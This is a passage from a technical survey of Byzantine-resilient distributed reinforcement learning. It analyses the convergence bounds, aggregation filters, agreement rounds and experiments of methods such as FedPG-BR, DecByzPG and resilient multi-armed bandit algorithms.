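The robots used neural networks with one hidden layer of 30 units for the policy, critic and reward model, but the convergence theorems assume that the critic and reward model are linear in fixed features. With a linear critic, averaging the agents' parameters also averages their predictions, and the equation for the limit has a single solution. Neither holds for a neural network. Averaging or trimming its parameters across agents can mix hidden units that compute different features.

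Other assumptions fail in the experiment. Learning rates stayed constant, at 0.01 for the critic and the reward model and 0.001 for the policy, whereas the theorems require rates that shrink towards zero. The robots' positions and velocities vary continuously, while the theory assumes a finite number of states.

The two counting arguments still apply, because an agent can compare copies of a parameter vector without knowing what kind of model it belongs to. An attack within the limit therefore cannot affect the neural-network version of FRAC-MARL either. However, this version is not guaranteed to converge to a good critic and policy even without an attack. The experiment gives some evidence that it does so for one task, but could hardly have shown an effect of the attack on FRAC-MARL.

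### If an agent lies

The most important assumption is that all agents are honest. A Byzantine agent could disrupt learning by corrupting messages it relays or by sending false messages of its own, and the algorithm tolerates the former much better.

Suppose hub 1 in the ten-agent network falsifies everything it relays. The theorems no longer apply, because hub 1 sends to nine neighbours and the limit is one corrupted transmission. But hub 1 controls only one of the routes between any two honest agents, so at least two true copies of each message still arrive, enough for the receiver to accept it. This assumes that the adversary attacks no links at the same time, and that each agent can tell which neighbour a message came from. Without the second assumption, hub 1 could send the other hubs a false message in agent 7's name, and they might relay it.

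An older rule by Dolev covers this case in general. As *Partition Detection in Byzantine Networks* (2024) describes it, an agent accepts a message once it has arrived over $t+1$ routes that share no relay, where $t$ is the maximum number of Byzantine agents. Dolev showed that honest agents can communicate reliably if and only if the network is $(2t+1)$-connected, meaning that at least $2t+1$ agents must be removed to split it. *Practical Byzantine Reliable Broadcast on Partially Connected Networks (Extended version)* (2021) notes that his solution assumes authenticated and reliable links. Dolev therefore assumes that agents can be Byzantine but links are reliable, while Lee and Panagou assume the reverse. For one Byzantine agent, his rule also requires two copies and a 3-connected network, a condition the ten-agent network meets.

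Reliable relaying does not help when a Byzantine agent sends the same false estimate to all its neighbours, because the copies agree and the other agents accept it. FRAC-MARL sets no limit on the size of an accepted value, so it offers less protection here than the trimmed mean. If one of the ten agents always sends the same parameters, the other nine give them a weight of 1/10 at every step. The distance between the nine agents' own parameters and the fixed ones then halves about every seven steps if nothing else moves them. Figura and colleagues proved that this takeover happens in undefended consensus learning.

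A lying hub can also make agents accept different values. Suppose hub 1 sends 0 to hub 2 and agent 4, but 10 to hub 3 and agent 5. Agent 4 then holds two copies of 0 and one of 10, so it accepts 0, while agent 5 holds two copies of 10 and one of 0, so it accepts 10. An ordinary agent cannot do this, because everyone receives the same three copies of its message, each either relayed by a hub or received directly. The hubs therefore need to be more trustworthy than the other agents.

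A better filter could not fix this weakness without giving up exact convergence, because Xie and colleagues showed that one lying agent can steer any algorithm that always finds the exact optimum when all agents are honest. FRQD-learning is such an algorithm. To defend against both false links and false agents, a designer could first count copies and then take the trimmed mean of the accepted values. This would limit the damage from a lying agent but bring back the error from trimming honest agents whose rewards differ.

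The quick check of the network also does not apply if relays may be Byzantine. Yuan and Ishii define robustness for messages that travel over several links, and their condition has to hold for every possible set of faulty agents. If any five of 100 agents may be faulty, there are about 75 million sets of exactly five to check. *Resilient Quantized Consensus in Multi-Hop Relay Networks* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition of this kind for approximate agreement, which is a much weaker result than exact convergence to the average.

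The honest-agent assumption suits a fleet that one owner built and maintains, with an enemy who can only interfere with its radio. Such a fleet could also use digital signatures. If each message carries its sender's signature and the time step, a receiver can recognise an altered copy, and one intact copy is enough. With F = 1, two hubs then suffice instead of three, which reduces the ten-agent network to 17 links. Counting copies is mainly useful for a team that cannot manage keys or lacks the computing power to sign every message.

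FRAC-MARL assumes that every agent correctly observes the full state and everyone's actions. Robots that learn each other's positions over the same radio links would have to filter those reports too, before choosing an action or computing a TD error.

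## Learning one shared task by policy gradient with agreement rounds

In the shared-task setting, lying agents can go unnoticed only if their false estimates stay within the noise of the honest agents' estimates. This noise shrinks as the honest agents gather more experience, so a team that includes lying agents can still get arbitrarily close to a stationary point. A designer needs to know how many trials this takes, and whether an agent needs fewer of them in the team than it would alone.

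The main methods for this setting do not use a critic. Each agent runs its policy for a fixed number of steps to generate a trajectory $\tau$. From this trajectory, it computes a noisy estimate $g(\tau \mid \theta)$ of the policy gradient. It averages these estimates over a batch of trajectories and sends out the average.

### Filtering gradients at a server

*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced FedPG-BR. It suits agents such as hospitals that want to learn a treatment policy together without sharing patient records. A trusted server filters the agents' gradients, averages those that remain, then takes several policy steps using small batches of its own.

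The filter assumes that the gradient estimate from any trajectory lies within a known distance $\sigma$ of the true gradient, so two honest gradients are never more than $2\sigma$ apart. The server finds the gradients that lie within $2\sigma$ of more than half of all the gradients, picks whichever of them is closest to their average, and keeps every gradient within $2\sigma$ of that one. Large batches bring honest gradients closer together, so the server first tries a smaller threshold and uses $2\sigma$ only if too few gradients pass. The method tolerates any faulty fraction $\alpha$ below one half.

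Fan and colleagues state that the filter never discards an honest gradient, which is slightly too strong. In a counterexample where the true gradient is 0 and the unit of length is half the threshold, six honest agents send 1, another sends −1, and three Byzantine agents send 3, 3 and 1.22. The average of all ten is 1.22, so the server centres its filter on the false message with that value and drops the honest −1. The damage is limited because any gradient that passes is within five units of the true one, although the paper claims three.

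For an expected squared gradient length of at most $\varepsilon^2$, each of $n$ agents needs

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{n^{2/3}\varepsilon^{10/3}} + \frac{\alpha^{4/3}}{\varepsilon^{10/3}}\right)$$

trajectories. (In the paper, ε stands for the squared length, so the exponents of ε there are half as large.) More agents reduce the first term but not the second, which is the price of the Byzantine agents.

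The tests used ten agents, three of them Byzantine. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, two undefended methods did worse with the faulty team than with a single learner. When the Byzantine agents acted at random, these methods did not learn at all. FedPG-BR did about as well as it did with ten honest agents. It lost only a little when the attackers knew how the filter worked and shifted their gradients as far as they estimated it would allow.

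Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, report that existing robust aggregation methods for server-based teams fail against their Normalized attack. Earlier attacks were designed to move the policy update as far as possible, whereas this one is designed to turn it as far as possible from its proper direction. Filters based on distance are vulnerable because, once the true gradient is shorter than the threshold, a false gradient can point the opposite way and still pass.

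A stationary point may be far from the best policy, partly because an agent that never tries an action cannot learn its value. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses exploration directly, for tasks small enough for a table of values. A server receives averages from all agents, puts a confidence interval around each, and finds the largest group of agents whose intervals share a common point. It then averages that group's results, capping the weight of agents that report unusually many samples. If every agent has $k$ samples with noise $\sigma$, the error is of order $\tfrac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}\big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}+\alpha\big)$, up to logarithmic factors, so it vanishes as agents collect more data. In the online method, the server adds a bonus to the values of rarely tried actions, and all honest agents follow the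 resulting policy. An agent asks for an update only when its count for some state, action and time step has doubled, which keeps communication low. The guarantee bounds the total reward that honest agents lose while learning, provided the share of faulty agents stays below a limit slightly under one third. An offline version learns from logged data and instead uses cautious value estimates for rarely tried actions. It finds a near-optimal policy if the data cover the task well enough.

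### Reusing old gradients to save trials

ByzPG, by Jordan and colleagues, also relies on a server and tolerates any fraction of faulty agents below one half. It requires only a bound $\sigma^2$ on the variance of the gradient estimates, which is a standard assumption for policy gradients without faults. It also needs fewer trials because the agents rarely estimate the gradient from scratch.

In each iteration, with probability $p$, every agent samples a large batch of $M$ trajectories and the server aggregates the gradients. Otherwise, the server alone samples a small batch of $m$ trajectories and corrects its previous gradient estimate:

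$$v_t = v_{t-1} + \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[g(\tau_i \mid \theta_t) - \omega(\tau_i)\, g(\tau_i \mid \theta_{t-1})\Big].$$

The sum estimates how much the gradient has changed since the last step. Both terms use the same trajectories, so most of the noise cancels if the policy has changed little, and a few trajectories are enough. This scheme comes from PAGE-PG, a 2022 method for a single learner.

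The trajectories come from the new policy $\theta_t$, but the second term should estimate the gradient at the old one. The importance weight

$$\omega(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau \mid \theta_{t-1})}{p(\tau \mid \theta_t)}$$

corrects for this by giving more weight to trajectories that the old policy would have produced more often. The environment's own probabilities cancel, so the learner needs only the two policies to compute it. Long trajectories make the weights unstable. If every action in a 500-step trajectory was one per cent more probable under the old policy, the weight is about 145. The proof therefore assumes that the variance of the weights is at most a constant times the squared distance between the two policies' parameters.

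In the small-batch steps, Jordan and colleagues found that filtering other agents' gradients would add more bias than it would save in variance, so the server works alone. They give the number of trajectories per agent as

$$O\!\left(\frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{n^{1/2}\varepsilon^3} + \frac{1}{n\varepsilon^3}\right).$$

This bound seems too optimistic. The proof divides the variance of a small-batch correction by $n$, which would be right if all $n$ agents sampled a batch, but in ByzPG only the server does. Without that division, the same argument gives $O\big(\alpha^{1/2}/\varepsilon^3 + 1/(n^{1/2}\varepsilon^3)\big)$. A hundred honest agents would then learn ten times as fast as one, rather than a hundred times. The error does not affect the method without a server, because there every agent samples small batches.

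### Removing the server

If every agent runs ByzPG as its own server, all agents start with the same parameters, but a Byzantine agent can send each of them a different gradient in the first iteration. A robust aggregation rule limits the effect without removing it, so the honest agents take slightly different steps. They then follow different policies and estimate gradients at different parameter values, and these differences can grow with every iteration.

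DecByzPG, the decentralised method of Jordan and colleagues, adds rounds of agreement to stop this drift. Each iteration runs as follows.

1. All agents make the same random draw, which selects a large batch with probability $p$ and a small one otherwise. The first batch is always large.
2. Each agent samples its trajectories with its own current policy, in its own copy of the environment.
3. It estimates the gradient, directly from a large batch or by the correction formula from a small one. In place of $v_{t-1}$, it uses $(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})/\eta$, the direction in which it actually moved.
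4. It sends the estimate to all other agents and aggregates the estimates it receives.
5. It takes a step of size $\eta$ in the resulting direction, which gives provisional parameters.
6. It exchanges these parameters with the others in $\kappa$ rounds of averaging agreement.

At the end, all agents return their parameters from the same randomly chosen iteration.

For the aggregation, agents may use any $(\alpha, C)$-robust aggregator. If $h$ honest agents send $x_1,\dots,x_h$ with average $\bar x$, its output $\hat x$ must satisfy

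$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat x - \bar x\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{C\alpha}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i,l} \mathbb{E}\lVert x_i - x_l\rVert^2,$$

where the sum runs over pairs of honest agents. The error must therefore shrink both when honest messages move closer together and when there are fewer liars. The geometric median and Krum do not meet the second requirement by themselves, because they can differ from the average even when nobody lies.

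Bucketing solves this by having each agent sort the messages into random groups, average each group, and apply the rule to the averages. When fewer agents are faulty, the groups can be larger and the result comes closer to a plain average. With 3 faulty agents among 13 and the geometric median as the rule, groups hold at most two messages, which gives seven groups, at most three of them containing a false message. The appendix writes the geometric median with squared distances. Implementing that formula as written would give the plain average, which offers no protection.

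### How agreement rounds work

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues introduced averaging agreement in 2021 in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, a paper on decentralised learning in general. Older agreement methods tolerate a faulty fraction that falls towards zero as the number of parameters grows, which makes them useless for neural networks. Averaging agreement asks for less. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two good agents' parameters, where the good agents are a large group of honest ones. After $\kappa$ rounds, the largest distance must be at most

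$$\frac{D}{2^{\kappa}},$$

and the average of the good agents' parameters must have moved by at most $C_{\text{avg}}\,D$, for some constant $C_{\text{avg}}$.

The first condition stops the drift. If the lies add a gap of $g$ in every iteration, the gap after agreement settles at no more than $g/(2^\kappa-1)$, which is about a thousandth of $g$ for $\kappa=10$.

More agreement rounds do not reduce the permitted shift of the average, because that shift depends on how far apart the agents were before the first round. The remedy is to keep the agents close together beforehand, which Jordan and colleagues point out variance-reduced gradients do. When honest agents' gradients differ little, a robust rule lets Byzantine agents push the honest ones only slightly apart, so the agreement step adds little bias.

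Agents can reach averaging agreement by minimum diameter averaging (MDA). In each round, an agent receives everyone's parameter vectors, chooses the required number of them so that the largest distance between any two is as small as possible, and averages the chosen vectors.

Four honest agents hold the values 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4, and a fifth agent lies. Each honest agent averages the four of the five numbers that lie closest together. If the liar sends 50, every honest agent drops it and gets 2.2, the honest average. The liar does more damage by sending 2.49 to two agents and 1.91 to the other two. For the first two, the numbers from 2.1 to 2.49 span 0.39, less than the 0.40 spanned by the honest values, so they drop 2.0 and get 2.32. The other two drop 2.4 and get 2.08. The largest gap between honest agents falls from 0.40 to about 0.25. If the liar had sent 2.49 to everyone, all four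 would have agreed at once, but on 2.32 instead of 2.2.

A round of MDA does not always halve the gap, although Jordan and colleagues state that $\kappa$ rounds shrink it by a factor of $2^\kappa$. Suppose that 3 of 13 agents are liars, and that seven of the honest agents are very close to 0 and the other three are at 1. By sending numbers near 1 to some agents and near −1 to others, the liars can keep the gap at about 0.9 after one round. If they repeat this, the agents need six or seven rounds for each halving. A designer should therefore treat $\kappa$ as the number of halvings and allow several rounds for each. The extra rounds require more messages but no more trials.

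Like the exhaustive search of Liu and colleagues, MDA is impractical for large teams because the number of possible groups grows exponentially. In greedy diameter averaging, each agent keeps the vectors closest to its own. This is fast, but fewer than one fifth of the agents can be faulty, compared with one quarter for MDA.

### What the theorem assumes

DecByzPG tolerates a faulty fraction below one quarter. The Byzantine agents may change from one iteration to the next, but they cannot tamper with stored parameters or with messages between honest agents. The guarantee also rests on these conditions:

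- Every agent can send messages to every other, in synchronised rounds. An agent whose message fails to arrive counts as Byzantine.
- All agents have identical environments.
- All agents have access to a common source of random numbers.
- The policy is smooth in its parameters, and the gradient estimates and importance weights have bounded variance.

In theory, agents can generate common random numbers using protocols that tolerate Byzantine members. In practice, Jordan and colleagues suggest, they can use a pseudorandom generator with a seed derived from the starting parameters. But an adversary who knows the seed also knows which iteration's parameters the agents will return, and it can save its attack for the steps just before that iteration. The proof bounds the average over all iterations, so it guarantees little about a single iteration that the adversary knows in advance. Agents who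 want the full guarantee should therefore draw the random number that selects the iteration only after training.

### The bound and its four terms

After $T$ iterations, the parameters $\theta$ of every good agent satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{4\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi_0]}{\eta T} + \frac{C'\sigma^2}{M}\Big(\alpha+\frac1n\Big) + O(2^{-\kappa}).$$

$\Phi_0$ measures how far the starting policy is from the best return, plus the error of the first gradient estimate. The first term of the bound shrinks as training goes on. The second comes from noise in the large batches. Averaging over $n$ agents reduces this noise, but the part proportional to $\alpha$ remains because hostile agents can send false estimates that are hard to distinguish from honest, noisy ones. The last term is the remaining disagreement between agents.

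The step size $\eta$ must stay below a limit of order

$$\min\!\left(\frac{p}{\sqrt\alpha},\ \sqrt{pn},\ 1\right).$$

The first of these limits comes from having no server. In every small-batch iteration, the agents filter one another's gradients, which adds some bias. This bias builds up until the next large batch, on average $1/p$ iterations later. A smaller step size keeps the gradients similar from one iteration to the next, so less bias builds up.

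To reach a squared gradient length of $\varepsilon^2$, the agents choose $M$ of order $(\alpha+1/n)/\varepsilon^2$ and $p=1/M$. The expected number of trajectories per agent is then

$$O\!\left(\frac{\alpha^{3/2}}{\varepsilon^4}+\frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{n\varepsilon^4}+\frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{n^{1/2}\varepsilon^3}+\frac{1}{n\varepsilon^3}\right).$$

| Term | What causes it | Effect of a larger team with the same α |
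|---|---|---|
| $\alpha^{3/2}/\varepsilon^4$ | Short steps to contain the filtering bias, and large batches to leave liars less noise to hide in | none |
| $\alpha^{1/2}/(n\varepsilon^4)$ | The same short steps, with the batches that ordinary noise requires | falls as $1/n$ |
| $\alpha^{1/2}/(n^{1/2}\varepsilon^3)$ | Larger batches because of the liars, even when the filtering bias does not limit the step size | falls as $1/\sqrt n$ |
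| $1/(n\varepsilon^3)$ | The ordinary cost of learning, divided among the agents | falls as $1/n$ |

Without Byzantine agents, only the last term remains, and each of the $n$ agents needs $1/n$ of the trajectories that a single agent would need alone. If the number of Byzantine agents stays fixed while the team grows, each agent needs on the order of $n^{-3/2}\varepsilon^{-4}+n^{-1}\varepsilon^{-3}$ trajectories, so larger teams still learn faster.

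If a fixed fraction of the team is faulty, the bound is much weaker, of order $1/\varepsilon^4$, which Jordan and colleagues compare with the ordinary policy gradient for a single agent. But a single agent can also use PAGE-PG, which needs only $1/\varepsilon^3$. Below some ε that depends on α, the theorem therefore guarantees an agent no benefit from joining the team.

The four terms also leave out a minimum number of trajectories per agent. Since the step size has a fixed upper limit, the agents need at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations, and each iteration takes at least one trajectory per agent. So beyond a certain size, a larger team no longer helps, even if every agent is honest.

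### Which agents the guarantee covers

The good agents make up at least a share $1-\alpha-\bar\epsilon$ of the team, where the margin $\bar\epsilon$ is positive and $\alpha+\bar\epsilon$ must be below one quarter. The proof multiplies part of the bias by $10/\bar\epsilon$, so a small margin weakens the guarantee. With 3 faulty agents among 13, the margin must be below 1/52, and the guarantee covers all ten honest agents. But the factor $10/\bar\epsilon$ then exceeds 520, which is not visible in the $O$ notation.

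Jordan and colleagues' argument that most honest agents stay close together has a gap. For each agent, they bound the probability that its aggregated gradient is far from the honest average, then use a Chernoff bound to conclude that this rarely happens to many agents at once. A Chernoff bound requires independent events, but all agents aggregate largely the same messages, so one unlucky set of honest gradients can leave every honest agent vulnerable to the Byzantine agents at the same time.

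The theorem may still be repairable. Adding up the agents' errors gives a valid bound without independence, though it is larger by a factor of about $n$. A better repair would be to require the aggregation rule to meet the stricter definition that Ruan and colleagues use, which limits the error for every set of messages, rather than only on average as the definition here does. All honest agents' results would then be close to the honest average at the same time, and the Chernoff bound would be unnecessary.

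### Tests on CartPole and LunarLander

Jordan and colleagues tested DecByzPG on two standard simulated tasks. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and in LunarLander it must land a spacecraft. They plotted the honest agents' average return against the number of trajectories per agent and repeated each experiment ten times. With no Byzantine agents, a group of 5 learned faster than a single agent, and a group of 13 learned faster still.

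In the attacked teams, 3 of the 13 agents were Byzantine, the largest number the theorem allows. The experiments tested three attacks. Under RandomAction, the Byzantine agents choose their actions at random and send the resulting gradients. Under LargeNoise, they send random vectors with a large variance. Under AvgZero, they collude to make the average of all gradients close to zero. For example, if the ten honest gradients average $g$, each Byzantine agent can send $-\tfrac{10}{3}g$.

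The researchers compared DecByzPG with single-learner PAGE-PG and with Dec-PAGE-PG, in which the agents average all gradients without agreement rounds.

| Attack | Dec-PAGE-PG on CartPole | Dec-PAGE-PG on LunarLander | DecByzPG on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomAction | hardly affected | fails | close to Dec-PAGE-PG without an attack |
| LargeNoise | badly affected | – | close to Dec-PAGE-PG without an attack |
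| AvgZero | badly affected | – | close to Dec-PAGE-PG without an attack |

The written results single out only RandomAction for LunarLander. In every case, the attacked DecByzPG team also learned faster than the single learner. This is better than the theorem guarantees for a fixed fraction of faulty agents, and suggests the worst case is rare in easy tasks.

The result for random actions on CartPole shows how weak a test with simulated faults can be. Earlier work had simulated faults in this way, by disturbing how an agent acts or which rewards it sees. On an easy task, a team with no defence can pass such a test, so passing it is very little evidence that a defence works.

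The two stronger attacks are also fairly easy to filter. Large random vectors stand out by their length, and a gradient of $-\tfrac{10}{3}g$ is over three times as long as the honest average and points the opposite way. None of the attacks resembles the Normalized attack on a gradient's direction, or the slightly false, hard-to-detect gradients that did the most harm to good aggregation rules in image classification.

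The comparison also does not show how much the agreement rounds contribute. Dec-PAGE-PG lacks both robust aggregation and agreement, so the absence of either could explain its failures. Testing a version with robust aggregation alone, against dishonest agents that send each recipient a different message, would have separated the two effects.

The experiments also depart from the theory in some details. The agents updated their policies with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, whereas the theorem covers plain gradient steps. Large batches had 50 trajectories on CartPole and 96 on LunarLander, while small batches had 4 and 32 respectively. The probability of a large batch was 0.2 in both tasks, but the sample bound uses $p=1/M$, which is 0.02 for CartPole. On CartPole, an agent therefore sampled about 13 trajectories per iteration on average, compared with 50 if every batch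 had been large.

### Different environments and missing links

Few real fleets meet all the conditions of the theorem. Cars that learn in different cities do not have exactly the same task, so the error due to heterogeneity returns. Fan and colleagues also list the assumption of identical agents as a limitation of their server-based method. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' decentralised learning method was designed for differing data and delayed messages, but its proof covers only the limit of infinite training and does not give the number of samples needed.

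DecByzPG also needs a link between every two agents. In a sparse network, information takes many steps to spread, and robust methods slow it down further. Li, Cao and Song, in *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks*, studied this problem in 2026 for decentralised optimisation in general. They describe a network by its spectral gap $1-\lambda$, which is close to zero if information spreads slowly. For existing Byzantine-resilient methods based on decentralised gradient descent, the initial phase in which the network holds the team back lasts on the order of

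$$(1-\lambda)^{-6}$$

iterations. Halving the gap makes this 64 times as long. In a ring, twice as many agents means roughly a quarter of the gap, and the initial phase becomes about 4,000 times as long.

Some methods that don't protect against faulty or hostile agents are much less sensitive to the network's structure because they correct the bias that sparse links cause. Li and colleagues warn that simply adding a robust aggregation rule to such a method can make errors accumulate. They propose a different correction, scaled dual ascent, to combine resilience with faster learning on sparse networks.

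## Working out what resilience costs in speed

An agent gains from joining a partly faulty group only if the honest members save it more trials than the faulty ones add. This comparison makes sense only for a shared task, which every agent could also learn alone.

### When the DecByzPG bound favours the group

DecByzPG, the policy-gradient method with agreement rounds, becomes PAGE-PG when there is only one agent. That agent needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ trajectories to reach an ε-stationary point. Dividing the bound that Jordan and colleagues proved for a group of $n$ agents by this number gives

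$$\frac{\text{group}}{\text{alone}} = \frac{\alpha^{3/2}+\alpha^{1/2}/n}{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{n}} + \frac1n,$$

where α is the faulty fraction. Joining the group pays if the ratio is below one.

The next table converts the ratio into trajectories per agent. It sets all constants to one, including the noise in the gradient estimates, so the entries allow only rough comparisons.

| Learner | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
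|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 13 agents, none Byzantine | 77 | 77,000 |
| 13 agents, one Byzantine | 580 | 4.4 million |
| 13 agents, three Byzantine | 1,690 | 15 million |
| 13 agents, three Byzantine, trusted server | 210 | 210,000 |

At ε = 0.1, each member of a group with one Byzantine agent still needs 42 per cent fewer trajectories than it would alone, but with three Byzantine agents it needs 69 per cent more. At ε = 0.01, even one Byzantine agent makes the group's bound more than four times the bound for learning alone. A group of 13 agents breaks even with learning alone at an ε of about 0.05 with one Byzantine agent and about 0.19 with three.

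A larger group can dilute a fixed number of Byzantine agents. At ε = 0.01, a group of 36 or more can include one and still break even. But if the faulty fraction stays the same as the group grows, it must be below about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ for the group to break even at any size. This limit is 22 per cent at ε = 0.1 but less than 5 per cent at ε = 0.01.

Including the omitted constants would mostly make the group's result worse relative to a lone agent's. One factor in the proof, which applies only to the group, is at least 58 with one Byzantine agent among 13 and at least 520 with three. The figure of 77 is also slightly too low, because each agent needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations, here 100, and each iteration uses at least one trajectory.

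The server's figure of 210 comes from the published bound, which includes a doubtful division by $n$. Without that division, the figure rises to about 760. A trusted server would still beat a lone agent, but by much less.

The comparison also depends on which algorithm the lone agent uses. An ordinary policy gradient needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ trajectories, which is 10,000 at ε = 0.1 and 100 million at ε = 0.01. The group with three Byzantine agents needs fewer at both values. Only a lone agent that reuses old gradients, as PAGE-PG does, needs fewer than the group.

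### Why the group still won in the experiments

In Jordan and colleagues' experiments, 13 agents, three of them Byzantine, learned both tasks faster than a lone agent using PAGE-PG. This is consistent with the table because the bound is an upper limit that holds for any attack, and the group can do much better when the attack is easy to filter, as the three simulated ones were. The researchers also recorded returns instead of gradient lengths, so the ε the agents reached is unknown. If most of the useful learning happened while ε was above 0.19, the group would also have the better bound.

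Another reason is that the two largest terms in the sample bound come from the short steps needed to limit the filtering bias between large batches. In the CartPole experiment, a large batch came every five iterations on average, rather than every 50 as in the setting used for the bound, so the bias had much less time to build up.

If filtering bias does not limit the step size, only the last two terms of the ratio remain. For three Byzantine agents among 13, they add up to 0.21, which is nearly a fivefold saving at any ε. The experiments are closer to this case than to the worst case, but a better-designed attack might change that.

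An agent that cannot tell which case applies can spend half its trajectories learning alone and half learning with the group, then test both policies in its own environment and keep the better one. Not counting the tests, this takes at most twice as many trajectories as the faster of the two methods.

### Bandits, the case with one state

How much resilience slows learning is known more precisely for multi-armed bandits, which are learning problems with a single state. At every step an agent picks one of $K$ options, or arms, and receives a random reward whose average depends only on the arm. For example, an advertiser may choose which ad to show and count each click as a reward of 1. An agent's regret is the expected reward it loses by not always picking the best arm.

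A lone agent can use UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each arm's average reward so far and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms the agent has rarely tried. If arm $k$ is worse than the best arm by $\Delta_k$ on average, the regret after $T$ steps is at most

$$\sum_{k:\,\Delta_k>0}\left(\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_k} + \Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\Delta_k\right).$$

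Small gaps are expensive because an agent needs on the order of $1/\Delta_k^2$ tries to notice them, and each try costs $\Delta_k$.

Zhu, Koppel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits*, adapted UCB1 to a group in which each honest agent has at most F Byzantine neighbours. All agents face the same arms. At each step, an honest agent does the following:

1. It sends its neighbours two numbers per arm: how often it has tried the arm and its average reward.
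2. For each arm, it ignores neighbours with too little experience, meaning those whose number of tries, multiplied by a constant κ between 1 and 2, is below its own.
3. If more than 2F neighbours remain, it drops the F highest and F lowest averages and averages the other $b$ with its own. Otherwise it uses only its own.
4. It adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2g\ln t/m}$, where $m$ is its own number of tries, and picks the arm with the highest total.

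The factor $g$ is 1 if the agent uses only its own average. Otherwise it is

$$g = \frac{\kappa}{4} + \frac{\kappa}{4(b+1)} + \frac{1}{(b+1)^2}.$$

The regret bound is the same as for UCB1 except that $8g$ replaces 8. With κ = 1, $g$ is about 0.63 for one neighbour's average and 0.28 for ten. It never falls below 0.25, so the bound improves on UCB1's by at most a factor of four, however many honest neighbours an agent has.

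Agents share only averages of their own rewards, not estimates that include other agents' numbers. Zhu and colleagues show why with an example of four agents, all linked to one another, and an arm whose reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The Byzantine agent always reports 1/3. If the honest agents repeatedly trim and mix their estimates, the expected estimate falls from 1/2 to 11/24 after one step and never recovers. An average of an agent's own rewards becomes more accurate as the agent tries the arm more often, so a false report can survive trimming only if it becomes more accurate too.

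### What the group guarantees compared with UCB1

Zhu and colleagues prove that no honest agent's regret exceeds the UCB1 bound on any network. If every agent has at least $3F+1$ neighbours, the total regret of the honest agents is strictly below the sum of their UCB1 bounds. This is because the agent that has tried an arm the fewest times keeps all its honest neighbours in step 2. At least $2F+1$ of its neighbours are honest, so at least one average remains after trimming. Checking this condition only requires counting neighbours, which is far easier than checking r-robustness.

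The size of this advantage is less certain. Zhu and colleagues state that it grows with $\ln T$, but their proof swaps the order of a sum over agents and a maximum over time, and the result can be smaller than the quantity they need to bound. The argument still works for the last step, where at least one agent benefits, so the advantage is positive but possibly tiny.

The theorems also compare the group with UCB1's regret bound, not with its actual regret. One experiment had 10,000 steps and four arms with average rewards of 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.3. The bound for this problem is about 2,580, but even an agent that always picked the worst arm would have an expected regret of only 2,000. Any agent would therefore stay below the bound at this scale, so the experiments are better evidence.

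In that experiment, one of five agents was Byzantine and reported average rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which made the second arm look best. Each one-way link existed with probability 0.8. Every honest agent did better than with UCB1 alone, even though the theorem's condition is met only when every link is present. In a fixed network of ten agents, two of them Byzantine, more links led to lower regret.

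When the links changed randomly at every step, however, the group sometimes did worse than lone agents. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that theory and practice may differ here. They also compared two kinds of changing network, both with an average of 4.5 neighbours per agent and at most one Byzantine agent per neighbourhood. The results differed clearly depending on whether every agent always had at least four neighbours, so a designer should consider the size of the smallest neighbourhood as well as the average.

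In a simulation with ten advertising firms, a version with a much smaller exploration bonus did significantly better than the version with a proof, which explores more than it needs to, at least in these tasks. Shrinking the bonus also improves UCB1 for a single agent.

Earlier resilient methods by Vial and colleagues did not guarantee even this. They divide the arms among the agents to limit the damage one lying agent can do. According to Zhu and colleagues, when every agent explores all the arms, the coefficient of $\ln T/\Delta_k$ in those methods' bounds is above 8, so the guarantee is weaker than UCB1's.

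### Dividing the exploration among neighbours

Hu, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, aim for a saving that keeps growing with the size of the neighbourhood. Their algorithm, DeMABAR, divides time into epochs, each four times as long as the one before, and agents communicate only at the end of each epoch. Here α is the largest share of Byzantine agents in any honest agent's neighbourhood, not in the whole group, and must be below one half.

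At the start of an epoch, an agent has an estimate $\hat\Delta_k$ of each arm's gap. It plans to try the arm about

$$\frac{\lambda}{(1-2\alpha)\,v_i\,\hat\Delta_k^2}$$

times, up to a constant factor and a limit that rises with each epoch. It uses the remaining steps for the arm that looked best. The number $v_i$ is the size of the smallest neighbourhood, counting the agent at its centre, among agent $i$ and its neighbours. A single poorly connected neighbour therefore makes an agent explore more. The number λ is 512 times the logarithm of twice the number of agents times $T$.

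After each epoch, each agent sends its neighbours its total reward and planned number of tries for every arm. The receiver ignores neighbours that planned too few tries, unless that would exclude too many of them. It then trims the highest and lowest averages and uses the rest to estimate the gaps for the next epoch. DeMABAR never rules out an arm for good, so later rewards can correct a wrong estimate.

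Leaving out constants, the regret of each honest agent is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln T}{1-2\alpha}\left(\frac{\ln T}{v_i}\sum_{k:\,\Delta_k>0}\frac{1}{\Delta_k} + \frac{K}{\Delta\,v_{\min}}\right),$$

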